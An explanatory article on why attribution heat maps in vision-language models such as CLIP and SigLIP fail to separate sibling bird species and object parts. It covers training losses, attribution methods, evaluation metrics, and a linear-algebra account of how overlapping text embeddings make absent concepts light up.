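# Telling closely related concepts apart in vision-language models: why a heat map for one bird species lights up the whole bird

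## How a vision-language model is asked where a concept is

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. In its simplest form, it takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. That score is enough to search a photo collection with a sentence, or to sort images into categories that nobody has trained a classifier for.

The number describes the whole image, but people often want to know which part of the image it came from. An attribution method computes a score for each region of the image from the model's activations, gradients or attention. These scores are usually shown as colours over the photograph, and the resulting picture is called a heat map. The input text, such as "bird", "Blue Grosbeak" or "beak", is called the query.

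Heat maps can work well for telling apart a cat and a dog in the same photograph. They work much less well for sibling concepts (concepts of the same kind at the same level, such as two bird species) and for an animal and one of its parts. In these cases the heat maps often look alike and cover the whole animal, even when the named thing is not in the photograph. The reason lies in how the model computes the match score and how the heat map follows from it.

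### Two vectors and the angle between them

Much of the research on this problem uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector called an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in one common version). OpenAI trained the two networks together to match images with their captions, using 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

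A training step takes a batch of image-caption pairs, rescales every embedding to length 1, and multiplies every image embedding $x_i$ with every text embedding $y_j$. For vectors of length 1 this product, $x_i \cdot y_j$, is the cosine of the angle between them, known as their cosine similarity. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss for image $i$, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

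$$-\log \frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}$$

where $t$ is a learned scale. It shrinks when the image moves closer to its own caption or further from the others in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption across all the images. This is contrastive training: matching pairs pull together, and everything else pushes apart.

SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced, drops the competition within the batch. Every combination of an image and a text becomes a separate yes-or-no problem with the loss

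$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)}\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The learned offset $b$ is there because nearly all combinations are mismatches. It starts at −10 and $t$ starts at 10, so a pair at right angles begins with a predicted match probability of about 0.00005. The gain was mostly practical (less memory, better results with small batches), and a finished SigLIP model compares images and texts by cosine similarity just as CLIP does.

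Neither loss uses any information about location. Each caption is paired with a whole image, and any way of matching the two lowers the loss. Both losses also treat every other caption in the batch as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues themselves call noisy and imperfect. Most of the wrong captions for a bird photograph presumably have nothing to do with birds, so the model can rule them out by recognising that the picture shows a bird.

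In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept SigLIP's architecture but added some training on location. They attached a temporary decoder that learns to predict a bounding box for a caption describing one region. Over the last fifth of training, they added two further losses. One trains the image encoder to match, from a partial view, what a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full image. The other hides half the patches and trains the encoder to reproduce the copy's features there. They report clear improvements in localization over the original SigLIP.

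### From patches to a single vector

The image encoder in most of these models is a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced. It first cuts the image into square patches of equal size. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, and a beak may fill only a few of them. The encoder flattens each patch into a row of pixel values, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

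These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base-sized model. Each layer contains self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned transformations of the patch vectors, and $d$ is their length. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every patch with every other patch. Softmax turns each patch's comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the average of the rows of $V$ under those weights. (The rows of $Q$ are called "queries", but they are unrelated to the text query.) Every layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and adds their result to the layer's input.

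The final output for each square is its patch feature. The name is slightly misleading because self-attention works across the whole image from the first layer on, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out. The patch feature at the beak can therefore also contain information about the wings and tail, which is called intra-object leakage.

The encoder then reduces the 196 patch vectors to one image embedding. CLIP's vision transformer carries an extra vector, the class token, through all the layers, where it collects information from every patch. A learned projection turns its final state into the image embedding. SigLIP uses attention pooling instead of a class token. Its image embedding is a weighted average of the final patch features, with weights computed using a learned vector. In both models, the contrastive loss compares the text only with the image embedding, not with individual patch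 features.

### Three ways to draw the heat map

The most direct approach is to compare the patches with the text anyway. If $f_i$ is the feature of patch $i$ in the shared space and $y$ the text embedding of the query, the patch-text similarity map is

$$M_i = \frac{f_i \cdot y}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A heat map starts with one number per patch for how well that patch matches the query. These numbers are put back into the grid, enlarged to the size of the photograph and rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such maps for CLIP tended to mark the background rather than the object, with bright spots in places unrelated to the query. Rescaling also gives the best patch a 1 even if it matches the query badly, so a map for something absent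 can look as convincing as a map for something present.

Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much the match score would change if an internal value changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, an older architecture whose layers produce a stack of small grids, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $S$ the match score and $Z$ the number of positions, then

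$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if more of pattern $k$ would raise the score. The heat map $L$ is the sum of the grids, weighted by $\alpha_k$, with ReLU replacing negative totals with zero to leave only evidence in favour. In a vision transformer, each grid can be one coordinate of the patch features, laid out over the image.

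Grad-CAM and the similarity map are closely related, although their formulas look different. In an ordinary classifier that averages its last grids and applies one weight per grid and class, $\alpha_k$ equals that weight up to a constant. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Finer-CAM* that the text embedding replaces the class weights in CLIP. So if a model only averaged its patch features, Grad-CAM would multiply each patch feature by the text embedding and drop the negatives, giving the similarity map apart from rescaling.

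The third family works on the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, take the attention matrix $A$ of each head, multiply it entry by entry with its gradient $\nabla A$, remove negative entries and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

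The relevance matrix $R$ starts with each patch counting only towards itself. Each layer then updates $R$, so it includes information that reached the class token through other patches. The class token's row of the final matrix is the heat map. Heads are weighted using the gradient because they differ in importance, and a plain average over them distorts the result.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient without the attention weights. For each layer, it computes a match score from that layer's vectors, takes the gradient of the score with respect to the attention matrix, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the heads and the positions that receive information. It then averages the results over all layers and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, which gives the heat map. For SigLIP, it takes the gradient with respect to the attention weights of the pooling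 step instead of those between patches.

Bousselham and colleagues compared the methods on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level outlines of the object, using an open reproduction of CLIP. They thresholded each heat map at 0.5, then divided the area it shared with the outlined object by the total area the two covered. LeGrad scored 58.7%, the Chefer method 47.5% and Grad-CAM 44.5%. The methods do differ in how well they find an object, but every query named the class in the photograph, so a method that outlined the main object regardless of the query would not score any lower for it.

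The text never enters CLIP's image encoder, so the patch features and attention weights for a given photograph are the same for every query. The query affects the heat map only through the text embedding, either directly or through the gradient. Any difference between the maps for two bird species in one photograph must therefore come from the difference between their text embeddings.

In image generators such as Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers inside the network connect the text to the image by giving each word of the prompt a weight at each position in the image being generated. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) scales these grids of weights up to the size of the image and combines them across attention heads and generation steps into one heat map per word.

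### Labelled birds and concept bottlenecks

Testing whether a heat map can separate closely related concepts requires photographs with unusually detailed labels. The standard collection for birds is CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 images of 200 species, with labels for parts and attributes. It covers both difficult cases, since the species are sibling concepts under the parent concept "bird", and parts such as wings, beak and tail belong to the same animal. PartImageNet++ covers a wider range of objects. It adds outlines of parts to ImageNet, a large collection that otherwise labels whole objects, so a heat map for the paw of a kit fox can be checked against the outlined paw.

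Part labels matter most for concept bottleneck models, which depend on them for their explanations. These classifiers first convert an image into scores for concepts that people can name, such as "blue wings" or "thick beak" for birds, and then predict the class from those scores alone. Anyone who doubts a prediction can look up the scores behind it. Early versions needed training images with a label for every concept, which take a lot of work to collect. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes the now common shortcut of using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of the concept's name as the score. The list of concepts can come from a part dataset or from a language model's description of what each class looks like.

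The shortcut explains a prediction only if the score for "thick beak" comes from the beak. If the score comes from the blue body, because blue bodies and thick beaks occur together in the training data, the stated reason for the prediction is false. The score might then stay just as high in a photograph where a leaf hides the beak. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models implicitly assume that a concept representation also locates the concept. Some earlier models had training losses to enforce this, but CLIP's contrastive loss does not enforce it.

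### One photograph, two species

Zhang and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, a blue songbird from the Americas. The map for the correct species highlights mainly the body. The map for Grandala, a blue Asian species that is not in the photograph, is nearly identical. The two birds differ most visibly in wing colour, yet neither map singles out the wings. In this experiment the species were classes of a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder rather than text queries, but the class weights enter the Grad-CAM formula exactly where a text embedding would.

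An early hint of the problem came from Selvaraju and colleagues, who could easily separate a cat from a dog in the same picture but remarked that the coarse map left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Ten years later, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, ran several attribution methods on a range of bird-related concepts and again got maps that spread over the whole animal. A query for the beak, or for a species not in the photograph, lights up the whole bird. They attribute this to semantic leakage, the part of one concept's heat map that comes from the overlap of its text embedding with another concept's.

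## What a correct heat map for one species would show

A heat map that lights up a Blue Grosbeak when the query is "Grandala" isn't necessarily a mistake. The blue body is a real reason to think of a Grandala, so a map of reasons should include it. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, complain that researchers have never agreed on what these maps are for. Without some agreement, nobody can say whether the Grandala map is wrong.

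### Four ways to be closely related

Sibling species are mutually exclusive, so one bird cannot be both a Blue Grosbeak and a Grandala. But every Blue Grosbeak also belongs to the parent concept "bird", so the maps for "Blue Grosbeak" and "bird" can cover the same pixels and both be correct.

A part covers only some of its object, so the correct outline for "beak" is a small area within the outline for "bird". An attribute such as "blue" covers whatever surfaces have that colour, which may be several parts or half of one. Queries often combine an attribute with a part. For example, "red epaulets", which Zhang and colleagues tried on a photograph of a bird, names both a colour and a body part.

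Two identical maps are therefore suspicious for an object and its part, harmless for a species and its parent, and ambiguous for siblings.

### Two kinds of evidence

Characteristic evidence for a concept is everything in the image that raises its match score, including features it shares with closely related concepts. Discriminative evidence is only what raises that score relative to the score of a named alternative.

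To make this exact, suppose that the match score of concept $c$ is a sum of contributions from the patches:

$$s(c) = \sum_i e_i(c)$$

For a model that simply averages its patch features, this holds with $e_i(c) = f_i \cdot y_c$, up to a factor that is the same for every query. For a real vision transformer, it is an approximation. The characteristic evidence for $c$ is the set of patches where $e_i(c)$ is positive, along with the value at each patch. The discriminative evidence for $c$ over $d$ is the set of patches where $e_i(c) - e_i(d)$ is positive.

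Here is an example with invented numbers for a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, with the patches grouped by body part:

| Region | Blue Grosbeak | Grandala | Grosbeak over Grandala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Wings | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The body contributes most of the Grosbeak's score but little of its lead over the Grandala. Most of that lead comes from the wings, partly because they lower the Grandala's score.

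Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use a stricter, all-or-nothing version. They take the features with a positive gradient for the class and discard every feature that also has a positive gradient for one of the classes the model confuses with it. In the example, that leaves the wings and throws away the body's surplus of 1. With enough rivals it could leave nothing at all, since a feature has to be unique to survive. (Their vocabulary differs too: they call the larger set "discriminative" and the smaller one "uniquely discriminative".)

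The region that distinguishes a species depends on which other species it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues compared one yellow bird with three similar species and found the difference in the wing, the head or the back, depending on the species. A request for "the distinctive region" of a species is therefore incomplete unless it names the comparison species.

Elisha and colleagues organise heat maps by the user's question. "Why husky?" has no stated alternative, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" has one, and "Why dog?" is about the parent concept. The scheme is useful, but it is inconsistent about the first kind of question, which is the most common. They describe explanations without an alternative as showing whatever supports the class, yet say that an explanation for "husky" should emphasise the fur pattern or blue eyes that separate huskies from other dogs. A map of the whole dog fits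 the first description but not the second, which treats other dogs as an unstated alternative. Much of the disappointment with whole-bird maps probably comes from the same confusion, because people type a single name and expect a comparison.

### Four queries, two standards

The correct heat map for the query "Blue Grosbeak" on the Blue Grosbeak photograph depends on what the map is meant to show. If it is meant to show evidence characteristic of the species, a map that highlights the whole bird, with the body brightest, is a good result. If it is meant to show what separates the bird from a Grandala, the wings should be brightest and the body should nearly vanish. Viewers can't tell from the picture which standard applies, so they can't judge whether a whole-bird map is correct.

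Querying the same photograph with "Grandala" should produce a similar map of characteristic evidence, because that evidence is again the blue body. The strength (a total of 5 instead of 10 in the example) and the wings should differ. Reversing the signs in the last column of the table gives the discriminative evidence for Grandala over Blue Grosbeak. None of the reversed entries is positive, so the discriminative map should be blank. In a real photograph it need not be completely blank. Zhang and colleagues ran this reverse comparison on several images and found some traits that favoured the absent class.

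A viewer who reads the map as "here is the Grandala" wants it blank when the image contains no Grandala. Bilgiç and colleagues set a weaker condition. They call an attribution hallucinated when the average value of the absent concept's map is at least as high as that of the present concept's map. A Grandala map with the same shape as the Grosbeak map and 90% of its strength would pass, even though the two would look identical on screen after the usual rescaling.

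If a photograph shows a Grosbeak beside a Grandala, someone who asks which bird is the Grosbeak wants a heat map that covers the whole Grosbeak and leaves out the Grandala. Neither kind of evidence gives that map on its own. The characteristic evidence for "Blue Grosbeak" includes the blue bodies of both birds, while the discriminative evidence covers mainly the Grosbeak's wings. A method would have to use the discriminative evidence to pick the bird and then outline it.

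Everyone agrees where the beak is, but a correct map for the query "beak" may still cover more than the beak. Feathers and wings also make it likely that a beak is in the picture, and a model trained on whole images and captions may well have learned to use them. They would then be characteristic evidence for the model's score. A comparison needs an alternative here too, such as "bird" or "wing", and the beak should be the strongest evidence for "beak" over either one. A separate question is whether the whole-bird map is an error of the attribution method or accurately reflects an odd model, which determines whether the method or the model needs fixing.

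### The model's reasons and a person's reasons

Faithfulness is how well a heat map shows what the model used, and agreement with people is how well it matches what a person would have marked. A map can have one without the other. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a photograph that CLIP correctly labels "water ouzel", a small bird that feeds in streams. When the researchers blocked groups of patches inside the network and measured how far the match score fell, they found that the important region was the water. A faithful map of that prediction therefore marks the stream, and a crisp outline of the bird would be wrong about what CLIP used, even though it would look much better.

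If a concept bottleneck model scores "thick beak" from the colour of the body, a faithful map highlights the body and reveals the fault, while a method that always trimmed the map to the beak would hide it. A map that highlights a smaller area is better only if the model relies on equally localized evidence, or if the user wants to find the beak rather than explain the model's score.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko point out in *RISE* (2018) that human judgement cannot establish whether a heat map is faithful, meaning that the region it marks was the true cause of the model's decision. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth say the same of user studies in general in *FunnyBirds* (2023), although they value such studies for showing whether explanations help anyone.

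In a user study, for example, Bilgiç and colleagues showed 200 people heat maps on photographs that contained at least two different objects. Without seeing the query, participants guessed which of two named objects the model was focusing on, or chose "none of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the map had conveyed it. This tests whether a map is legible but cannot show whether it is faithful. If a photograph shows a horse next to a dog, a map covering the whole horse is perfectly legible.

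### Masks and boxes

The usual measure of agreement with people is intersection over union, the score on which LeGrad beat the older methods. With $H$ for the thresholded heat map and $M$ for the hand-drawn mask, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

The average of this score is the mIoU. It detects maps that miss the object or spill into the background.

With a mask of the whole bird, the measure cannot detect a failure to separate siblings, because a map that exactly covers the Grosbeak scores 1 for either name. If the wings make up a quarter of the bird's area, a perfect map of the wings scores only 0.25, which is lower than the score of the map that doesn't distinguish the species. Bilgiç and colleagues also compute the score for queries that name an absent object, using the outline of the object that is present. A low value is good in this case, and the test catches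 maps that ignore the query. But a blue body is characteristic evidence for a Grandala, so a high value for the Grandala query on the Grosbeak image could be correct.

The energy-based pointing game uses a box instead of an outline and needs no threshold. It adds up the heat map's values inside the box and divides by the total over the image:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} L_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

This measure no longer penalises the wings-only map, but it gives both that map and the whole-bird map a score of 1, because all of their heat is inside the box. When the box surrounds the whole object, a higher score shows only that less heat falls on the background. Zhang and colleagues use such boxes for birds and cars, but interpret higher scores as better localization of fine detail.

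Masks of parts are much more informative for a query like "beak". If the beak is 2% of the bird, a map covering the whole bird gets an IoU of 0.02. *DEAL* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024), which trains models to separate the concepts within a category, made this comparison for ten bird parts, and unmodified CLIP scored about 10%. For a species name, a mask of the wings helps only if someone has already established that the wings distinguish the species and that the model uses them. A photograph of both species with a separate mask for each would also work, because whole-bird masks can then show whether the map covered the named bird, which they can't do in a photograph of one bird.

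### Removing pixels

Deletion and insertion, which *RISE* introduced, test a heat map's faithfulness by changing the image. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order from the highest heat map value to the lowest and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map highlights the pixels the model relies on, confidence drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

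Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the details vary a lot. Agarwal and colleagues replace about 0.5% of the pixels with random noise at each of 100 steps, which destroys about half the image, and record whether CLIP's answer is still correct. Bilgiç and colleagues blur the pixels in 20 steps.

All these versions also give the model images unlike anything in its training data. When there is a grey hole in the bird, the model's confidence may fall because of the hole itself rather than because of what the hole hides. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts with the real photograph and stays close to it for a while, whereas insertion starts with something like a black square.

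For sibling species, a more basic problem is that the curve follows only one class. Deleting the blue body lowers the confidence in "Blue Grosbeak", so a map that marked the body gets a good score, even though the deletion also removes the evidence for "Grandala". Elisha and colleagues list this among the main gaps in current evaluation.

A map of discriminative evidence can even do worse on such a test. Using the image classifier VGG-19, Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Removing the pixels chosen by their method, which suppresses shared evidence, lowered the confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't suppress shared evidence. They explain that the regions that distinguish a class are not always the ones whose removal lowers its confidence most. In the invented example above, removing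 the body lowers the Grosbeak's score by 6 points, while removing the wings lowers it by 3.

Bilgiç and colleagues test an orthogonal projection that removes from the query's text embedding what it shares with other concepts. They draw the heat map with the altered embedding but compute the confidence with the original one. This sensibly keeps the test the same for maps made with and without the projection, but it means they judge a map of what is specific to the name by its effect on a score that also includes what is shared.

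### Following the sibling as well

Zhang and colleagues proposed the relative confidence drop to fix this. Let $p^c$ and $p^d$ be the confidences in the target and in the most similar class, and let a star mark their values after masking the highest-ranked pixels:

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

Suppose masking lowers the target from 0.70 to 0.40. If the sibling falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the relative drop is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the sibling falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the relative drop is only 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, because the mask removed more of what the two species share. The target's deletion curve is the same in both cases. If masking the wings made the bird look more like a Grandala and the sibling rose to 0.35, the relative drop would be 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

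Of all the measures here, this one comes closest to testing discriminative evidence, but a mask that covers the whole bird can also score well. The formula equals the target's lead before masking minus its lead afterwards. Masking the entire bird reduces both confidences to almost zero, so the lead shrinks from 0.50 to about 0 and the score is about 0.50, better than any of the three results above. The measure makes sense only for small masks, so Zhang and colleagues stop at 5% and 10% of the pixels.

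The score also depends on which rival class a method uses to draw its map. The measure uses the most similar class, so a method that compares the target with the model's second guess is directly optimising the score, as the paper acknowledges. In its test on 525 bird species, comparing with the second guess raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, while comparing with the fourth guess left it at 0.174. The map from the fourth guess may still have correctly shown what separates the bird from a different species.

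Elisha and colleagues propose a variant for the question "Why this class and not the others in its group?" It averages the fall in the target's confidence with the mean rise in its siblings' confidence. They repeat this for masks covering 10% to 90% of the image, which brings the loophole back, because the largest masks leave little of the animal visible. Methods score lower on this than on questions about whole groups, and Elisha and colleagues suggest that the features siblings share make the task harder. That is plausible, but the two scores also use different formulas. If the target loses 0.30 and ten siblings share it equally, their average rise is only 0.03, however good the map.

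### Pairing a present name with an absent one

Bilgiç and colleagues test localization and false alarms together. For each photograph, they compute one map for the correct class and one for a class absent from the photograph. Pixels on the object in the correct class's map count as positives. The background pixels in that map and all pixels in the absent class's map count as negatives. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

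This sounds like a strict test of whether the map depends on the name. It is surprisingly lenient. Imagine a method that ignores the query and always returns a perfect outline of the main object. If the object fills 30% of the photograph, there are 1.7 images' worth of negative pixels. Of these, 1.4 are background, which the positives beat, and 0.3 lie on the object in the absent map, which they tie with. The AUROC is

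$$\frac{1.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3}{1.7} \approx 0.91$$

Bilgiç and colleagues report values of up to 0.88 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because object sizes vary, but a rise in the value can come from either a cleaner background or better separation of names.

The other weakness is how the evaluation chooses absent classes. On ImageNet, it draws one at random for each photograph from 445 classes. If each species has five close siblings among the other 444, a sibling will be drawn for only about 1% of the photographs, or some 48 of 4,276. Nearly all the tests pair a bird with something unrelated, such as a teapot, so the average score would barely drop even if every sibling pair failed.

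Yet CLIP itself often confuses siblings. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model sort CLIP's errors on ImageNet and found that 46.6% were confusions between visually similar categories. MS COCO, the second dataset that Bilgiç and colleagues use, doesn't help with species because it has a single category for birds. A proper test would always choose the nearest sibling as the absent class.

### Comparing maps with each other

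Heat maps can also be compared with each other, without masks. The measure that Li and colleagues call disentanglability adds up the distances between the heat maps for concepts in one category, such as "white head" and "yellow beak" for a bald eagle, and normalises the result to between 0 and 1. It detects maps that are copies of one another, as happens when the maps for different parts all highlight the whole bird.

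Disentanglability does not show whether maps differ for a good reason. When Li and colleagues trained a model only to push the maps apart, without the term that ties them to the object, disentanglability on ImageNet rose to 0.702, against 0.397 for their full method, but the maps were in the wrong places. On bird photographs, the version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder also has a higher disentanglability than the transformer version (0.679 against 0.596), but its maps match the true outlines of bird parts less well (6% against 10%). Li and colleagues used a different attribution method for each encoder, so the encoders may not be the cause, but the worse-placed maps still scored higher.

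Their companion measure, localizability, is the insertion test on a blurred image, measuring confidence in the concept itself, such as "yellow beak", instead of the category. It tests faithfulness to the concept's score, so it is less about location than its name suggests. If the model gets its score for "yellow beak" from the whole eagle, a map of the whole eagle does well. Only a part mask can show that the score comes from the wrong place.

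Williamson and colleagues apply a similar idea to competing classes. They draw maps for the model's first and second guesses and compute the share of the top 5% of pixels that the two maps have in common. A method passes if the median share is significantly below half. Grad-CAM failed on three of four image classifiers. It passed on the fourth, DenseNet, but failed there too when they took the map from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution. For sibling species, failing this test doesn't prove an error, because two maps of characteristic evidence should overlap heavily when the birds look much alike.

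### Birds with removable parts

None of these tests has a known right answer. Hesse and colleagues built one into FunnyBirds, a dataset of 50 cartoon bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can render any bird without a part, such as the beak, and they included birds with missing parts in the training set so that the model learns to handle such images. The drop in the model's score when a part is removed measures that part's importance, and a good heat map should rank the parts in the same order. A separate test checks whether maps for different species highlight the parts specific to each.

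The 50 species are drawn at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so about ten pairs should differ in only one part. For such a pair, we know before drawing a heat map which part the model uses to tell the two species apart, at least if it has learned them properly. Removing one part at a time assumes that the parts contribute separately, which Hesse and colleagues admit may not be true of a real network. The species are also classes of an image classifier rather than text queries, so the dataset cannot show what happens when two names have similar embeddings.

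## How overlap between two names makes an absent concept light up

In CLIP, a query affects the heat map only through its text embedding, so if the embeddings of "Blue Grosbeak" and "Grandala" are similar, their heat maps for the same photograph should be similar too. Bilgiç and colleagues turn this idea into a short proof. They assume that the embeddings of related names are not at right angles and that the heat map is linear in the text embedding, meaning that adding two embeddings adds their maps and halving an embedding halves its map. It follows that the map for an absent species contains a fainter copy of the map for the species that is present.

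The algebra is correct, but it is less clear how much of a real whole-bird heat map it explains, because the faded copy is one of two terms and the other can be larger.

### A faded copy of the right map

Let $y_A$ be the text embedding of a species in the photograph, $y_B$ that of a species that isn't there, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Both embeddings have length 1. Any vector splits into a part that runs along another vector and a part at right angles to it, so

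$$y_B = \cos\theta\; y_A + r, \qquad r \cdot y_A = 0$$

The leftover part $r$ is the residual, and its length is $\sin\theta$. Now let $F$ stand for everything an attribution method does to turn a text embedding into a heat map for this particular photograph. If $F$ is linear, then

$$F(y_B) = \cos\theta\; F(y_A) + F(r)$$

The first term is the ghost signal. With a cosine of 0.9, it adds a copy of A's map at 90% strength to B's map, so if A's map covers the whole bird, the ghost signal does too.

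For a photograph with several objects, $y_B$ splits into a weighted sum of the embeddings of everything present, plus a residual at right angles to all of them:

$$F(y_B) = \sum_i \beta_i\, F(y_{A_i}) + F(r)$$

A query for "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog should therefore faintly highlight both animals. Bilgiç and colleagues show such a photograph, and the standard methods do produce heat for "sheep" even though there is no sheep in it.

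The description of the weights $\beta_i$ as the similarity of the absent name to each present one holds only if the present names are at right angles to each other. Suppose two animals in the photograph have names with a cosine of 0.8, and the absent animal's name has a cosine of 0.6 with the first and 0.3 with the second. The weights are then 1.0 and −0.5, so the second animal's map is subtracted even though its name resembles the absent animal's.

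### Two invented birds

Suppose a model's embeddings have only three coordinates: one for the body that bird species A and B share, one for a mark on A's wing, and one for a mark that only B has. The text embeddings are A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The photograph shows bird A. The patch on its body has the feature (1, 0, 0). The patch on its wing has (0.5, 1, 0), since a wing also looks somewhat like the rest of the bird. Multiplying each patch feature by each text embedding gives the two maps, and the last two rows split B's map into its two terms:

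| | Body | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Map for A | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Map for B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ghost signal in B's map (0.64 × A's map) | 0.512 | 0.64 |
| Residual term in B's map | 0.288 | −0.24 |

B's map is as bright on the body as A's, even though B's mark is not in the photograph. The ghost supplies 0.512 of B's 0.8 brightness there. The other 0.288 comes from the residual, (0.288, −0.384, 0.6), which still contains some of the shared body. On the wing, the residual subtracts 0.24 from the ghost's contribution.

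Suppose the image encoder also represents the absence of B's mark as a negative number in the third coordinate. The body patch becomes (1, 0, −4/3) and the wing patch (0.5, 1, −2/3). A's map doesn't change, because A's embedding has a zero in that coordinate. The cosine and the ghost signal also stay the same. But B's map is now 0 on both patches, because the residual cancels the ghost signal.

The same two names can give a bright map or a blank one, depending on the image features. Bilgiç and colleagues say that the severity of the problem can be predicted from the text embeddings alone, but their lemma doesn't imply this, because it fixes the size of only one of the two terms relative to A's map.

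The ghost alone also can't meet their definition of a hallucination, which compares the averages of the two maps. The ghost is A's map multiplied by a number below 1, so its average is always lower than A's (as long as A's average is positive). With a cosine of 0.64, the residual must add at least 36% of A's average to make up the difference. In the table, B averages 0.6 and A averages 0.9, so this would not count as a hallucination, even though B's map lights up the body at full strength.

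The derivation doesn't use the fact that A is in the photograph. Swapping A and B shows that A's map also contains 0.64 times B's map, so by the same reasoning the correct map is partly a copy of the absent bird's map. The algebra describes what the two maps have in common, but we need outside knowledge to tell which one is the original.

B's own embedding has 0.8 on the body coordinate, so B's map would light up the body even if the model had never been trained on A. The word "leakage" may wrongly suggest that this activation comes from A. In the previous section's terms, the body is characteristic evidence for B.

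### Which heat maps are linear

The plain similarity map is exactly linear before rescaling. For the other methods the argument needs some repairs.

The paper's formula for Grad-CAM uses the wrong weight, the derivative of the match score with respect to the text embedding. Since the score is the product of the text and image embeddings, that derivative is just the image embedding, and the map would be the same for every query. This looks like a slip in the write-up, because Grad-CAM's maps did depend on the query in the experiments. On CLIP, they overlapped the object by 44.7% when the query named it and by 33.8% when it named something absent. The usual Grad-CAM weight is the derivative with respect to the patch features. That weight is linear in the text embedding, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero only at the end, so the split into ghost and residual still holds just before that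 step.

Setting negative values to zero does more harm when it is done before averaging. LeGrad and the Chefer method both do this within each attention head, then average over the heads (the formula that Bilgiç and colleagues give for LeGrad omits the zeroing). Suppose that at some patch one head contributes 0.5 to the score for "Grandala" and another contributes −0.5. A linear method would average these to 0, but setting the negative value to zero first gives an average of 0.25. The patch lights up even though the evidence for and against is equal, and this can happen whatever the angle between the names.

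The Chefer method also multiplies the results of successive layers. If every layer's update contains a ghost at 0.64 of its original strength, then relevance that passes through two layers' updates has a ghost at 0.64² ≈ 0.41, and through three, 0.64³ ≈ 0.26. The ghost therefore fades faster than the cosine would suggest on every path that uses more than one layer. Bilgiç and colleagues concede that the method is not strictly linear, but correctly argue that the ghost enters each layer's update linearly and accumulates from there.

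DAAM, the method for Stable Diffusion, reads its heat map from attention weights that have already gone through a softmax. At each position in the image, the weight of a word depends on $e^{u \cdot k}$, where $u$ is a vector for the position and $k$ a vector for the word. If B's word vector is $\cos\theta\,k_A + r$, then

$$e^{u \cdot k_B} = \left(e^{u \cdot k_A}\right)^{\cos\theta} e^{u \cdot r}$$

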